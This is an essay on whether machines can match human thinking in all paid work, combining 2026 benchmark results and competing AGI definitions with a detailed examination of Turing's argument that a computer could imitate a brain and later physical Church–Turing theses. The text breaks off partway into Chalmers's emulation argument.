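# Can Machines Match Human Thinking in All Paid Work? The Argument That the Brain Is a Machine, and the Evidence

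## What the two questions ask

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether a machine can think, and philosophers and engineers have argued about it ever since. For most of that time the argument had little bearing on wages. It has more now because companies sell AI systems that write software and reports and design logos, and these systems are improving from month to month.

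One question is whether AI now matches people in every economically relevant task, meaning every piece of work, mental, physical or personal, that someone pays to have done. As of November 2026 it does not. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six AI models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of the six lead Epoch's own index of AI capability. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 paid projects from the freelancing platform Upwork. Its main measure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. On 10 November 2026 the best model's rate was 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*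 (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The best model in October 2025 scored only 2.5%.

The other question is what would be possible for machines if the brain is a physical system. If it is, then some arrangements of matter think, and anyone who holds that an artificial arrangement could never think has to name something that brains have and no built thing could have. It takes further premises to show that a digital computer could think, or that people will ever find out how to build a machine that can.

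### Materialism, computationalism and machines

Materialism, also called physicalism, is the view that everything about the mind depends on physical processes. If two people in the same surroundings were identical down to the last atom, a materialist would expect their minds to be identical too. In the broad sense, a machine is a physical system whose behaviour follows from its parts and the laws that govern them. Digital computers and steam engines are machines in this sense, and most materialists would say the brain is too. People can already do the work that people are paid for, so the dispute is about artificial machines, meaning those that are made rather than grown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* restricts the word "machine" in the same way.

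Computationalism is a stronger claim than materialism. It holds that thinking consists in computation, the step-by-step handling of symbols or signals according to rules.

Materialism does not entail computationalism. Fermentation, for example, is an entirely physical process in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, but a computer that simulates it makes no wine. A materialist can hold that thinking is similar because it depends on the particular chemistry of nerve cells, and that a computer calculating what those cells do produces only a description of thinking. This view may be mistaken, but it is not contradictory. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether thinking is like fermentation in this respect or like arithmetic, where a computer that calculates a sum has actually done the addition.

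Computationalism also differs from what philosophers call strong AI, the claim that some artificial computation is thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that either could be true without the other. A programme might think in its own way even if human thinking involves something besides computation, and human thinking might be entirely computation even if nothing an artificial computer does amounts to thought.

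Matching people in paid work requires only the more modest claim of weak AI, that machines can act intelligently, whatever does or doesn't happen inside them. A client who orders a translation gets what she paid for if the translation is good. A machine therefore matches a person in a task if competent judges or buyers rate its results at least as good as a skilled person's. Translation is a cognitive task because its result depends on thinking and can be delivered as information. People also pay for manual tasks, such as cutting a steak, so Turing's decision to compare only intellectual capacities leaves out some paid work.

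### In principle, in practice and in fact

"A machine can do it" is ambiguous. It may mean that no law of nature or mathematics rules it out (in principle), that people could build a machine to do it with knowledge and resources they can obtain (in practice), or that somebody has already done so (in fact).

The claim that some machine could do whatever a human brain does is about what is possible in principle. It could be true even if the machine took a thousand years to build, or if nobody ever tried to build it.

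*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives a usable definition for claims about what machines can do in practice. It reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research organisation AI Impacts. The survey told respondents to count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. One such claim is that a leading laboratory could, within a year, build a machine that installs the electrical wiring in a new home. The respondents' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of becoming true within 17 years. Whether such a claim is true depends on money and know-how as well as physics.

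OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made a claim about what its agents can in fact do. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by the company's own assessment, they completed 46% of such tasks without human help by October 2026, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it out in a form that a computer can check. Both companies are reporting on their own products, but outsiders can in principle check such claims by looking at what the systems produced, without any argument about the nature of mind.

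People easily confuse these meanings. An enthusiast might argue that because the brain is physical, machines will replace office workers by 2030, without justifying the step from what is possible in principle to what will happen in practice. A sceptic might see a model make mistakes in a spreadsheet and conclude that machines will never think, treating a current failure as proof that something is impossible in principle.

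### What the word "all" does

The claim that AI matches people in all paid work covers every paid task, so one task that no existing machine can do is enough to refute it. Such a task can be found even in desk work. In the Remote Labor Index, the best model fell short of the professional on 58.7% of the projects. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects include those in which many files have to fit together, such as building plans or a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

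A perfect score would not establish the claim about all tasks either, because the index excludes manual work, conversations with the client and jobs that run for months.

The claim that matter can think, by contrast, needs only one example, and if materialism is true, a working human brain is one. But a brain grows, runs on living chemistry and learns for decades among other people. To conclude that a digital computer can think too, one needs a reason to believe that these differences don't matter.

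A counterexample is also limited by its date. A task that no machine can do in November 2026 refutes the claim that machines can do all tasks at that time, but a machine may do it in December. To refute the claim that machines could *ever* do all paid work, a sceptic would need a task that no possible machine could do, and a list of present failures, however long, does not provide one.

The order of the words also affects the meaning. "For every task there is a machine that does it" allows a separate machine for each task, such as a robot for welding and a programme for translation. "There is a machine that does every task" requires a single system that can do them all. Separate machines would be enough to replace workers task by task, but people who speak of *general* intelligence usually mean something closer to the single system.

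### Definitions of human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions roughly agree on this but differ in what they require.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must work largely without supervision and do better than people, not just as well. The definition isn't limited to mental work. "Most" means the systems don't have to outperform people at all such work, but the charter doesn't specify how much can be left out or how to measure it. Counting tasks, hours worked or wages paid could give different results.

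OpenAI has since become vaguer about what AGI means. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept AGI as the company's mission but did not restate the definition. When the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Unlike a spiritual concept, the charter's definition is at least roughly testable.

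The AI Impacts survey set a much higher bar. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition replaces "most" with "every" and adds price, so a robot that does a job very well but at ten times the wage fails. Grace and colleagues also made two allowances. They asked respondents to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is itself the advantage, as it is for a juror, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

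The same survey asked other respondents about the full automation of labour, which it defined in nearly the same words but for occupations instead of tasks. Researchers who answered the newest round in December 2024 put even odds on full automation of tasks by 2042 and of occupations only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. The gap is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 but could not say what causes it. They suggest that people may interpret the two questions differently, picturing physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task, or may slip back into thinking about adoption.

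*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI, without reference to the economy, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It derives ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and visual processing, from a standard theory in the psychology of intelligence testing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% signifies AGI. The paper states explicitly that it does not measure specialised know-how with economic value, motor skills or touch.

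These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues include musical rhythm among the abilities they test, so a system could outdo people at most paid work and still score below 100% because it fails at rhythm. A system that scored 100% might, like most well-educated adults, be unable to audit a company's accounts.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, uses a narrower standard. In it, Ethan Mollick asks whether an AI is as good as most experts at most of the intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He points out that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even by this standard, his verdict on Anthropic's newest model is "almost".

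### Nursing under each definition

A hospital nurse reads charts, works out the rate of a drip and notices when patients look worse than they did an hour ago. She also finds a vein, turns a man who cannot move himself and calms a frightened family.

An AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it would have the mental abilities that nursing draws on. It could do the arithmetic, remember yesterday's conversation, interpret what it sees and infer what the family is afraid of, since the definition includes reasoning about other people's mental states. But the definition's standard is a well-educated adult, not a nurse, so the system might lack the training. It could perhaps learn the parts of the job done at a desk as a student does, because the capacity to store new knowledge is among the ten abilities. The definition doesn't require hands, so the system could score 100% without being able to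 put a needle in a vein or turn a patient in bed.

The definition in OpenAI's charter requires machines to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but not all of it. On some ways of counting, machines that outperformed people in software, law, accounting, haulage and manufacturing would already meet that definition, even if people still did all the nursing.

Under the AI Impacts definition, machines would have to find the vein and turn the patient better than a nurse and for less money. If they failed at either task, nursing would not be fully automatable. A hospital's reluctance to buy the machines would not count against them. Comfort is harder to classify. If a dying patient wants a human hand because it is human, the definition disregards that preference. If nurses comfort people better only because no machine is yet good at it, machines would have to outdo them at that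 too. The survey's wording does not settle which reading is right, so each respondent had to decide. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become fully automatable, 56 answers fell under healthcare practitioners and technical workers, the group that includes registered nurses. Computer and mathematical jobs, the respondents' own field, received the most answers, with 91.

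### Which evidence bears on which question

Philosophical and mathematical arguments bear on what is possible in principle. Examples would be a proof that mathematicians can do something no computer can, or a good argument that thought requires living tissue. Measurements of the brain bear mainly on what is possible in practice, because they indicate how large and fast a machine might have to be. Evidence of what AI does in fact comes from controlled tests, observation in firms that use it, and studies of work with a physical or personal side. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how AI models handled more than 6,000 job tasks, derived from a US Department of Labor catalogue. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly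 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper also projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality. This projection concerns what is possible in practice, and it depends on recent trends continuing. All the tasks were text-based ones that a language model could attempt, so the results are evidence about a nurse's paperwork but not about whether a machine can find a vein.

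## Turing's argument that a computer could do what a brain does

Alan Turing is best known for a test in which a computer tries to pass for a person, but the test gives no reason to think that a computer could pass. His plainest explanation of why he thought one could is *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May 1951. In it, he defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. Turing had worked out a mathematical definition of computation in 1936, and by 1950, according to *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* (Hodges, 2008), his main job was to create and manage the software for Manchester University's new computer.

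### The argument in five premises

The argument takes up only a few paragraphs of *Can Digital Computers Think?*. Turing did not number its steps, but they come to this:

1. A brain is a sort of machine.
2. Calculation could in principle predict what that machine does.
3. A digital computer with the right programme can imitate any machine whose behaviour calculation can predict.
4. The computer can have enough storage and work fast enough.
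5. People can find the programme.

If all five are true, people can make a digital computer behave like a brain.

Turing treated only the premise about imitation as settled, because it rests on mathematics. He used an "if" when he introduced the idea that brains are machines, and told his listeners that they could reasonably challenge the assumptions about calculation, storage and speed. He thought the wisest criticism was that nobody knew how to write the programme. He fully agreed with it, but was inclined to believe that somebody would find such a programme.

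Turing's conclusion is about behaviour. In the same passage he also made the stronger claim that a computer imitating a brain "will also be a brain". Someone who thinks thought is like fermentation could accept that the computer would behave like a brain but deny that it was one.

### Universality and the three-state wheel

The mathematics is easiest to see in a toy example from Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A wheel clicks round by 120 degrees every second, so it has three resting positions. A lever can hold it still, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of the positions. A small table describes everything the wheel can do:

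| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

The wheel is a discrete-state machine, which means we can describe it as jumping between a finite number of definite states. To imitate it, a computer stores the table and a number for the current position. Every second it checks the lever, looks up the next position, writes that over the old one and prints "on" or "off". Someone who saw only the printed word could not tell the computer from the wheel.

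With a different table, the same computer imitates a different machine. Turing called digital computers universal because, given enough storage and time, they can imitate any discrete-state machine with only a change of programme. He measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of its number of states. This gives about 1.6 for the wheel and about 165,000 for the Manchester computer, which therefore had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states. Nobody could write out a table that long, so a programme that imitates a large machine has to calculate each entry as needed.

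In Turing's argument, it makes no difference what a computer is made of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century, would have run on wheels and cards and still been universal. Turing therefore considered it only a superficial similarity that brains and modern computers both use electricity. Hodges adds that the brain need not be organised like a computer, with a central unit working through instructions one by one, because the argument requires only that some discrete-state machine could do what thinking does.

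Turing wrote in 1950 that the nervous system is "certainly not" a discrete-state machine. His universality argument covers only discrete-state machines, so it doesn't apply directly to brains. Whether a computer could do what a brain does depends largely on how closely it has to imitate one.

### The imitation game

Turing uses a party game as his standard for a good imitation. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a computer takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man, so the interrogator is in effect choosing between a machine and a human.

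Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which would be absurd. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, points out that Turing offered the game as a criterion of thinking, not a definition. A machine might think in a way so unlike ours that the interrogator would recognise it at once, so losing the game doesn't prove that it cannot think. Whether winning proves that a machine can think is a question about consciousness. Turing's main reply on that question was that we can judge other people only by their behaviour too.

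Because the messages are typed, the witness's appearance and physical abilities don't count. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he didn't want to penalise it for failing to do well in beauty competitions, any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample questions, the witness has to add 34,957 to 70,764, and after about thirty seconds answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. Hodges thinks that Turing was least sure about separating intelligence from the senses and physical action, and that this part of the paper has attracted the most criticism.

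Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a modest target, since a machine could reach it and still be useless as a colleague.

### Whether the brain is the right sort of machine

Turing offered little direct support for the premise that a brain is a machine. The nearest he came was a comparison with an onion. When we can explain some operation of the mind mechanically, we tend to say that it is only a skin around the real mind. We strip off that skin and find another. Turing asked whether we would eventually reach the real mind or a last skin with nothing in it. If the last skin is empty, the whole mind is mechanical. He did not claim to know which we would find. He described this passage, and one beside it comparing ideas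 to neutrons in an atomic pile, as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, reads the onion as an open problem for science to investigate gradually. That seems right, and it means the analogy does not rule out a non-mechanical part of the mind.

Some of Turing's opponents argued that people are not machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that makes both come on together. Turing agreed that nobody could write a complete set of rules, but he thought the argument confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can know and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a man's body, for example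 that he squeaks if you pinch him. On his view, a person subject to laws of behaviour would be a machine, even if there were no complete set of rules of conduct.

Turing argued that no one can be sure of having searched long enough to say that there are no laws of behaviour. He had put a small programme on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, even in a thousand years.

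This defence works, since our failure to find the laws of human behaviour doesn't show that none exist. But it also weakens the premise that people can find the programme. If nobody can work out such a small programme from its replies, nobody is likely to work out the brain's by watching what people say and do. Looking inside the brain might be more informative.

A more technical objection is that nerve cells vary continuously, whereas a digital computer moves between distinct states. A small error about the size of an incoming nerve impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one. Turing replied by comparing the brain with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which engineers of his day used for certain calculations. If the analyser is used to calculate pi, its answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer cannot predict exactly what it will print. But Turing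 suggested that the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

Turing's reply is good enough for the imitation game, in which the computer has to be a believable person, not a copy of a particular one. But it makes the job look easier than it is. The differential analyser's answers all lie close to a known number, while conversation has no such number, and most of the problem is working out which replies would be believable.

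Hodges takes Turing to be claiming that a discrete system can approximate a continuous one as closely as desired. This claim needs qualifying because, as Turing himself wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If brains are that sensitive, an imitation that starts out very close will come to behave differently from the original, though it might still do what some brain could have done.

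Quantum mechanics adds a further problem. The physicist Sir Arthur Eddington had argued that the indeterminacy principle made a brain's behaviour impossible to predict, even in theory. Hodges points out that Turing mentioned this in the 1951 talk but not in the 1950 paper. Turing did not answer it. He had once found a similar idea attractive, writing in a letter of about 1932, quoted in *The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012), that we cannot know the exact state of atoms and electrons, and that we have a will that can determine what atoms in the brain do. *Turing* (2002), in the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, attributes this speculation to Eddington's influence.

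Turing could have given a partial answer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he suggested connecting a computer to something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, so that it would appear to have free will. If quantum events in the brain are simply random, and a computer can calculate the probability of each, then a computer with a random source could behave as a brain might, just as it could pass for the differential analyser. A random source would not help if a will moves atoms in ways that physics doesn't describe, but in that case the brain is not a machine in the relevant sense, and the argument's first premise is false.

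### Storage, speed and sixty programmers

Turing put figures on the storage that he thought a computer would need. The last column converts them into modern units.

| Store | Binary digits | Modern equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer, 1950 | 165,000 | 21 kilobytes |
| "Very practicable" with 1950 techniques | 10⁷ | 1.25 megabytes |
| Enough to play the imitation game | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
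| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10⁹ | 250 megabytes |
| Human brain | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ | 1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes |

The range for the brain covers other people's estimates. Turing favoured the low end and believed that the brain used only a very small fraction of its storage for the higher types of thinking. He supposed that most of the rest held visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man". These figures were guesses, and they don't fit with his 1951 talk, where he said that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. A hundred times that computer's 1950 capacity is about 1.65 × 10⁷ binary digits, or roughly a sixtieth of the 10⁹ he allowed for the game alone, although he may have had a newer machine in mind.

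In 1950 Turing was not worried about speed, because parts of computers already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He sounded more concerned in a BBC discussion in January 1952, when the mathematician Max Newman said that a computer could find the best move in chess by analysing every possible variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the time factor was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty. Copeland quotes the exchange in the introduction to Turing's paper.

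The philosopher Wolfe Mays, Turing's colleague at Manchester, thought that the machines might never be big enough. In *Can Machines Think?*, he argued that something can be logically possible but physically impossible. There may be no logical reason why elephants can't have wings, but there may be important physical ones. He believed that engineers were already finding a limit to the useful size of computers, and he considered a brain-imitating machine as large as the Empire State Building science fiction. The distinction is sound, but he was wrong about storage, since a cheap phone now holds many times 10⁹ binary digits.

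The remaining task was to write the programme. Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it. They would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just enough to fill the store he thought the game required. This calculation assumes no days off and, as Turing specified, no discarded work. It also depends heavily on his low estimate of the storage. The same team would need about 460 years to fill 10¹⁰ digits, and about 46 million years to fill 10¹⁵.

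Programmers would also have to know what program to write. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing compared programming a computer to imitate a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer is short of paper, which is a technical or financial problem, but even with enough paper he wouldn't know what to write.

### The child machine

As a faster method, Turing proposed writing a programme for a child's mind, which might be much shorter than one for an adult's, and then educating it. An adult's mind, he wrote, is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better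 one, as natural selection does with inherited variations. He thought this should be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what it had done just before a reward. Turing saw that this wouldn't be enough, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information a teacher can convey with them. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. The machine would therefore also have to take instructions in some language.

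Under this proposal, the last premise requires only a programme that learns and a way of teaching it, so nobody has to know what the programme of an adult mind looks like. Turing expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the pupil. Developers of modern language models work in broadly the same way. They write a learning procedure, and training sets the details that no programmer could write by hand.

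In 1950 Turing had almost no evidence that teaching a child machine would work. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but he thought the method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Mays objected that a child's mind may have a good deal more structure than Turing assumed when he compared it to a notebook. If so, programmers have more to write before the teaching can begin. In the discussion of January 1952, which Gonçalves describes in detail, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite suggested that a machine might be unable to learn from experience in general without some emotional apparatus, because people learn from what interests them, and their interests depend on appetites and drives. Both objections suggest that a child machine could be much harder to build than Turing hoped, though neither shows that it is impossible.

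### What machines supposedly cannot do

Many people accepted that machines could do a lot but insisted that no machine would ever do some particular thing. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists examples such as being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and learning from experience. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for only one narrow purpose. In the same way, he said, most English children might decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the machines' limits came from a lack of storage. In his view, for example, saying that a machine cannot behave in many different ways is just saying that it cannot store much.

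Turing argued that the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confuses malfunctioning with reaching a false conclusion. A machine in the sense of a mathematical abstraction never malfunctions, by definition. But a machine in perfect working order can still reach a false conclusion, for instance by generalising from too few cases.

Turing was right that generalising from the machines of 1950 was a poor way to find out what later ones could do, but it doesn't follow that machines can do everything on the list. Each ability still needs a demonstration, and for some it is hard to say what would count as one. Turing said that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt to do so would be idiotic. Mays complained that Turing gave no reason for this, and suspected that "enjoy" has no meaning without private feelings, which Turing's account left out. Learning from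 experience is easier to judge, because an observer can check whether performance improves.

The best-known objection of this kind comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could originate something. He added that if any discrete-state machine can, the Analytical Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed and a suitable programme, because it was universal. This is correct, but it leaves open whether any discrete-state machine can originate something.

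He also said that machines often surprised him, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he admitted that the surprises came largely from his own hurried calculations, and a roulette wheel can surprise people without originating anything. He made a stronger argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he noted that readers are tempted to add the word "only" to Lovelace's sentence. A machine can only do what we order it to do, but we can give orders without understanding what they will lead to, just as a gardener can grow a plant from seed without knowing how germination works. The child machine would be an example, because its teachers would not have written, or even foreseen, most of what it came to do.

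A related complaint is that computers only add and multiply. Gonçalves reports that in the 1952 discussion, Newman compared this complaint to looking at the mosaics in the churches of Ravenna through binoculars and deciding that they are just little coloured stones with cement in between, not pictures.

### The argument without a programme

Turing's last premise could be false even if the others are true, and people might never find the programme. A store of 10⁹ binary digits can hold 2 to the power 10⁹ different patterns, a number about 300 million digits long. If the other premises are true and 10⁹ digits are enough, at least one of those patterns would make a computer play the imitation game well, but the argument doesn't identify which.

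This claim is about what is possible in principle, but it is useful because anyone who says that no computer could behave like a brain has to explain which of the other premises is false. They could argue that the brain is not a machine, that no calculation can capture what it does even approximately, or that the storage and speed required would exceed what physics allows. They could also offer a mathematical proof that human minds can do something no computer can. Turing replied to the version of this objection based on Gödel's theorem that nobody had proved people to be free of the limits the theorem places on machines.

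The argument does not establish when, or whether, anyone will succeed, and Turing's own forecasts were tentative. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably pass for a person in typed conversation. He said only that machines more intelligent than ourselves, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The child machine makes success more plausible because it gives people something to try. But in 1950 Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that the only really satisfactory way to support his forecast was to wait until the end of the century and play the imitation game.

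## Later forms of the argument: simulated physics, copied brains and evolution

Universality covers only discrete-state machines, so Turing's argument applies to brains only if we also assume that a computer can calculate what a continuous physical system does, at least closely enough to imitate it. Later writers turned this assumption into an explicit thesis. Others looked for ways to build a thinking machine without working out its programme, either by copying a brain or by repeating what evolution did.

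### The physical Church–Turing thesis

According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a computer can calculate the behaviour of any physical system to any required accuracy. The name is misleading, because the original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward in 1936, is much narrower and does not address the behaviour of things like planets or nerve cells. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, point out that a "computer" was then a person who did calculations by rote. According to the original thesis, whatever such a clerk could work out by following fixed rules could also be worked out by a Turing machine, which is Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited storage.

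People often confuse following rules with being computable. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) cites two philosophers who wrote that a digital computer with the right programme and enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed input–output function". This is false, because Turing proved that no programme can tell in every case whether a given programme will eventually stop or run for ever, even though the answer depends entirely on rules. So even if a brain follows strict laws, it takes a further argument to show that a computer can imitate it.

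In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) stated a very strong form of the physical claim. He proposed that one universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system that can exist. Each step of the computation may involve only a finite part of the machine and must follow a rule that someone could write down in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the system. If the system behaves randomly, the computer must produce each outcome with the same probability as the system does.

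An ordinary digital computer cannot do this in classical physics and can only approximate. A ball's position can vary continuously, so the ball has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them, even though there are infinitely many such inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, whose storage elements can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and showed that it could perfectly simulate any real system with a finite number of basic states.

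His proof relies on the fact that nobody can completely isolate a real system from its surroundings. The quantum computer could approximate a perfectly isolated system as closely as anyone liked, but could not match it exactly. A system that exchanges heat with its surroundings, however, behaves like a random mixture of processes that the computer can run exactly. The computer matches such a system exactly by choosing among those processes with the right probabilities.

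This helps only if a brain has a finite number of basic states. Deutsch thought that what little was known supported this, and he cited a formula from black hole physics that limits how many distinguishable states can fit inside a surface of a given area. For a sphere big enough to hold a brain, the formula limits storage capacity, in Turing's sense, to about 10⁶⁸ binary digits. If the formula is right, a universal quantum computer could in principle simulate a brain perfectly. But the limit doesn't show how much storage a thinking machine would need in practice, and Turing guessed that 10⁹ digits would be enough for the imitation game.

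In principle, an approximate simulation doesn't need quantum hardware. Deutsch's machine can compute only mathematical functions that a Turing machine can also compute, and an ordinary computer can do the arithmetic of quantum theory, though it might take too long to be practical.

Deutsch presented his principle as a claim about nature that could be false, and left open whether every finite system in the universe obeys it. He saw no contradiction in a physical device computing what no Turing machine can. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe how people apply the principle to minds: the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws, so a universal quantum computer can simulate it. They are materialists but reject this argument, mainly because they think nobody could obtain the equations and measurements the simulation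 would need.

### Bold and modest versions

In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) separates a bold version of the thesis from a modest one. The bold version says that a Turing machine can compute any physical process. The modest version says only that it can compute any function that a physical system computes. For Piccinini, a process is relevant to the thesis only if a finite observer can use it to get the values she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that she must be able to choose the input, read the output and repeat the process. Unlike a thunderstorm, a pocket calculator meets these conditions.

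To refute the modest version, somebody would have to show that a machine more powerful than any Turing machine is physically possible. The best-known design uses a huge rotating black hole. A computer runs for ever on one path through space and time, while an observer takes another path on which only a finite time passes. The computer signals if a programme stops, so the observer can find out whether it ever does. The encyclopedia's objections are that a machine running for an infinite time is certain to break down, and that the nearest suitable black hole is probably out of reach. Piccinini sees little reason to believe that nerve cells can use anything so exotic.

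So the modest version is plausible, but it doesn't close the gap in Turing's argument, because it leaves open whether a brain computes. It implies only that if a brain does compute, a Turing machine could compute anything the brain can.

The bold version would close the gap because it covers brains whether or not they compute, but it is easier to attack. Suppose someone watches a radioactive sample for ever, writing 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random, the probability that any programme generates this sequence is zero, because there are so many more endless sequences than programmes. There is also a mathematical problem, because Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation can turn starting conditions that a computer can calculate into results that it can't. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied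 that such complicated starting conditions are unlikely to arise naturally. Copeland and Shagrir discuss both problems and conclude that nobody knows whether either version, bold or modest, is true.

The argument about paid work relies on a much weaker claim than the bold version. A computer would have to approximate only one kind of physical system, the brain, and only well enough to do what some competent person might have done. Neither randomness nor chaos, the rapid growth of small errors, rules this out. They may prevent a computer from predicting what a particular accountant will say on a given day, but the client only needs the accounts to be right.

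Piccinini warned in 2007 that claims about approximation are trivial if any approximation will do, and hard to assess if the approximation must be close. In paid work, at least, the buyer sets the standard. If the physicist Roger Penrose is right that some mathematical insight is beyond computation, no computer could meet that standard in all mathematical work.

Even the bold version wouldn't establish computationalism. As Piccinini points out, it applies to every physical system, so it can't show that brains are special. If it is true, a computer can also calculate what a stomach does, but nobody concludes from this that digestion is computation.

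### Chalmers's emulation argument

Turing's weakest premise was that people can find the programme. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, which first appeared in 2010, gives an argument that avoids this problem by copying a brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
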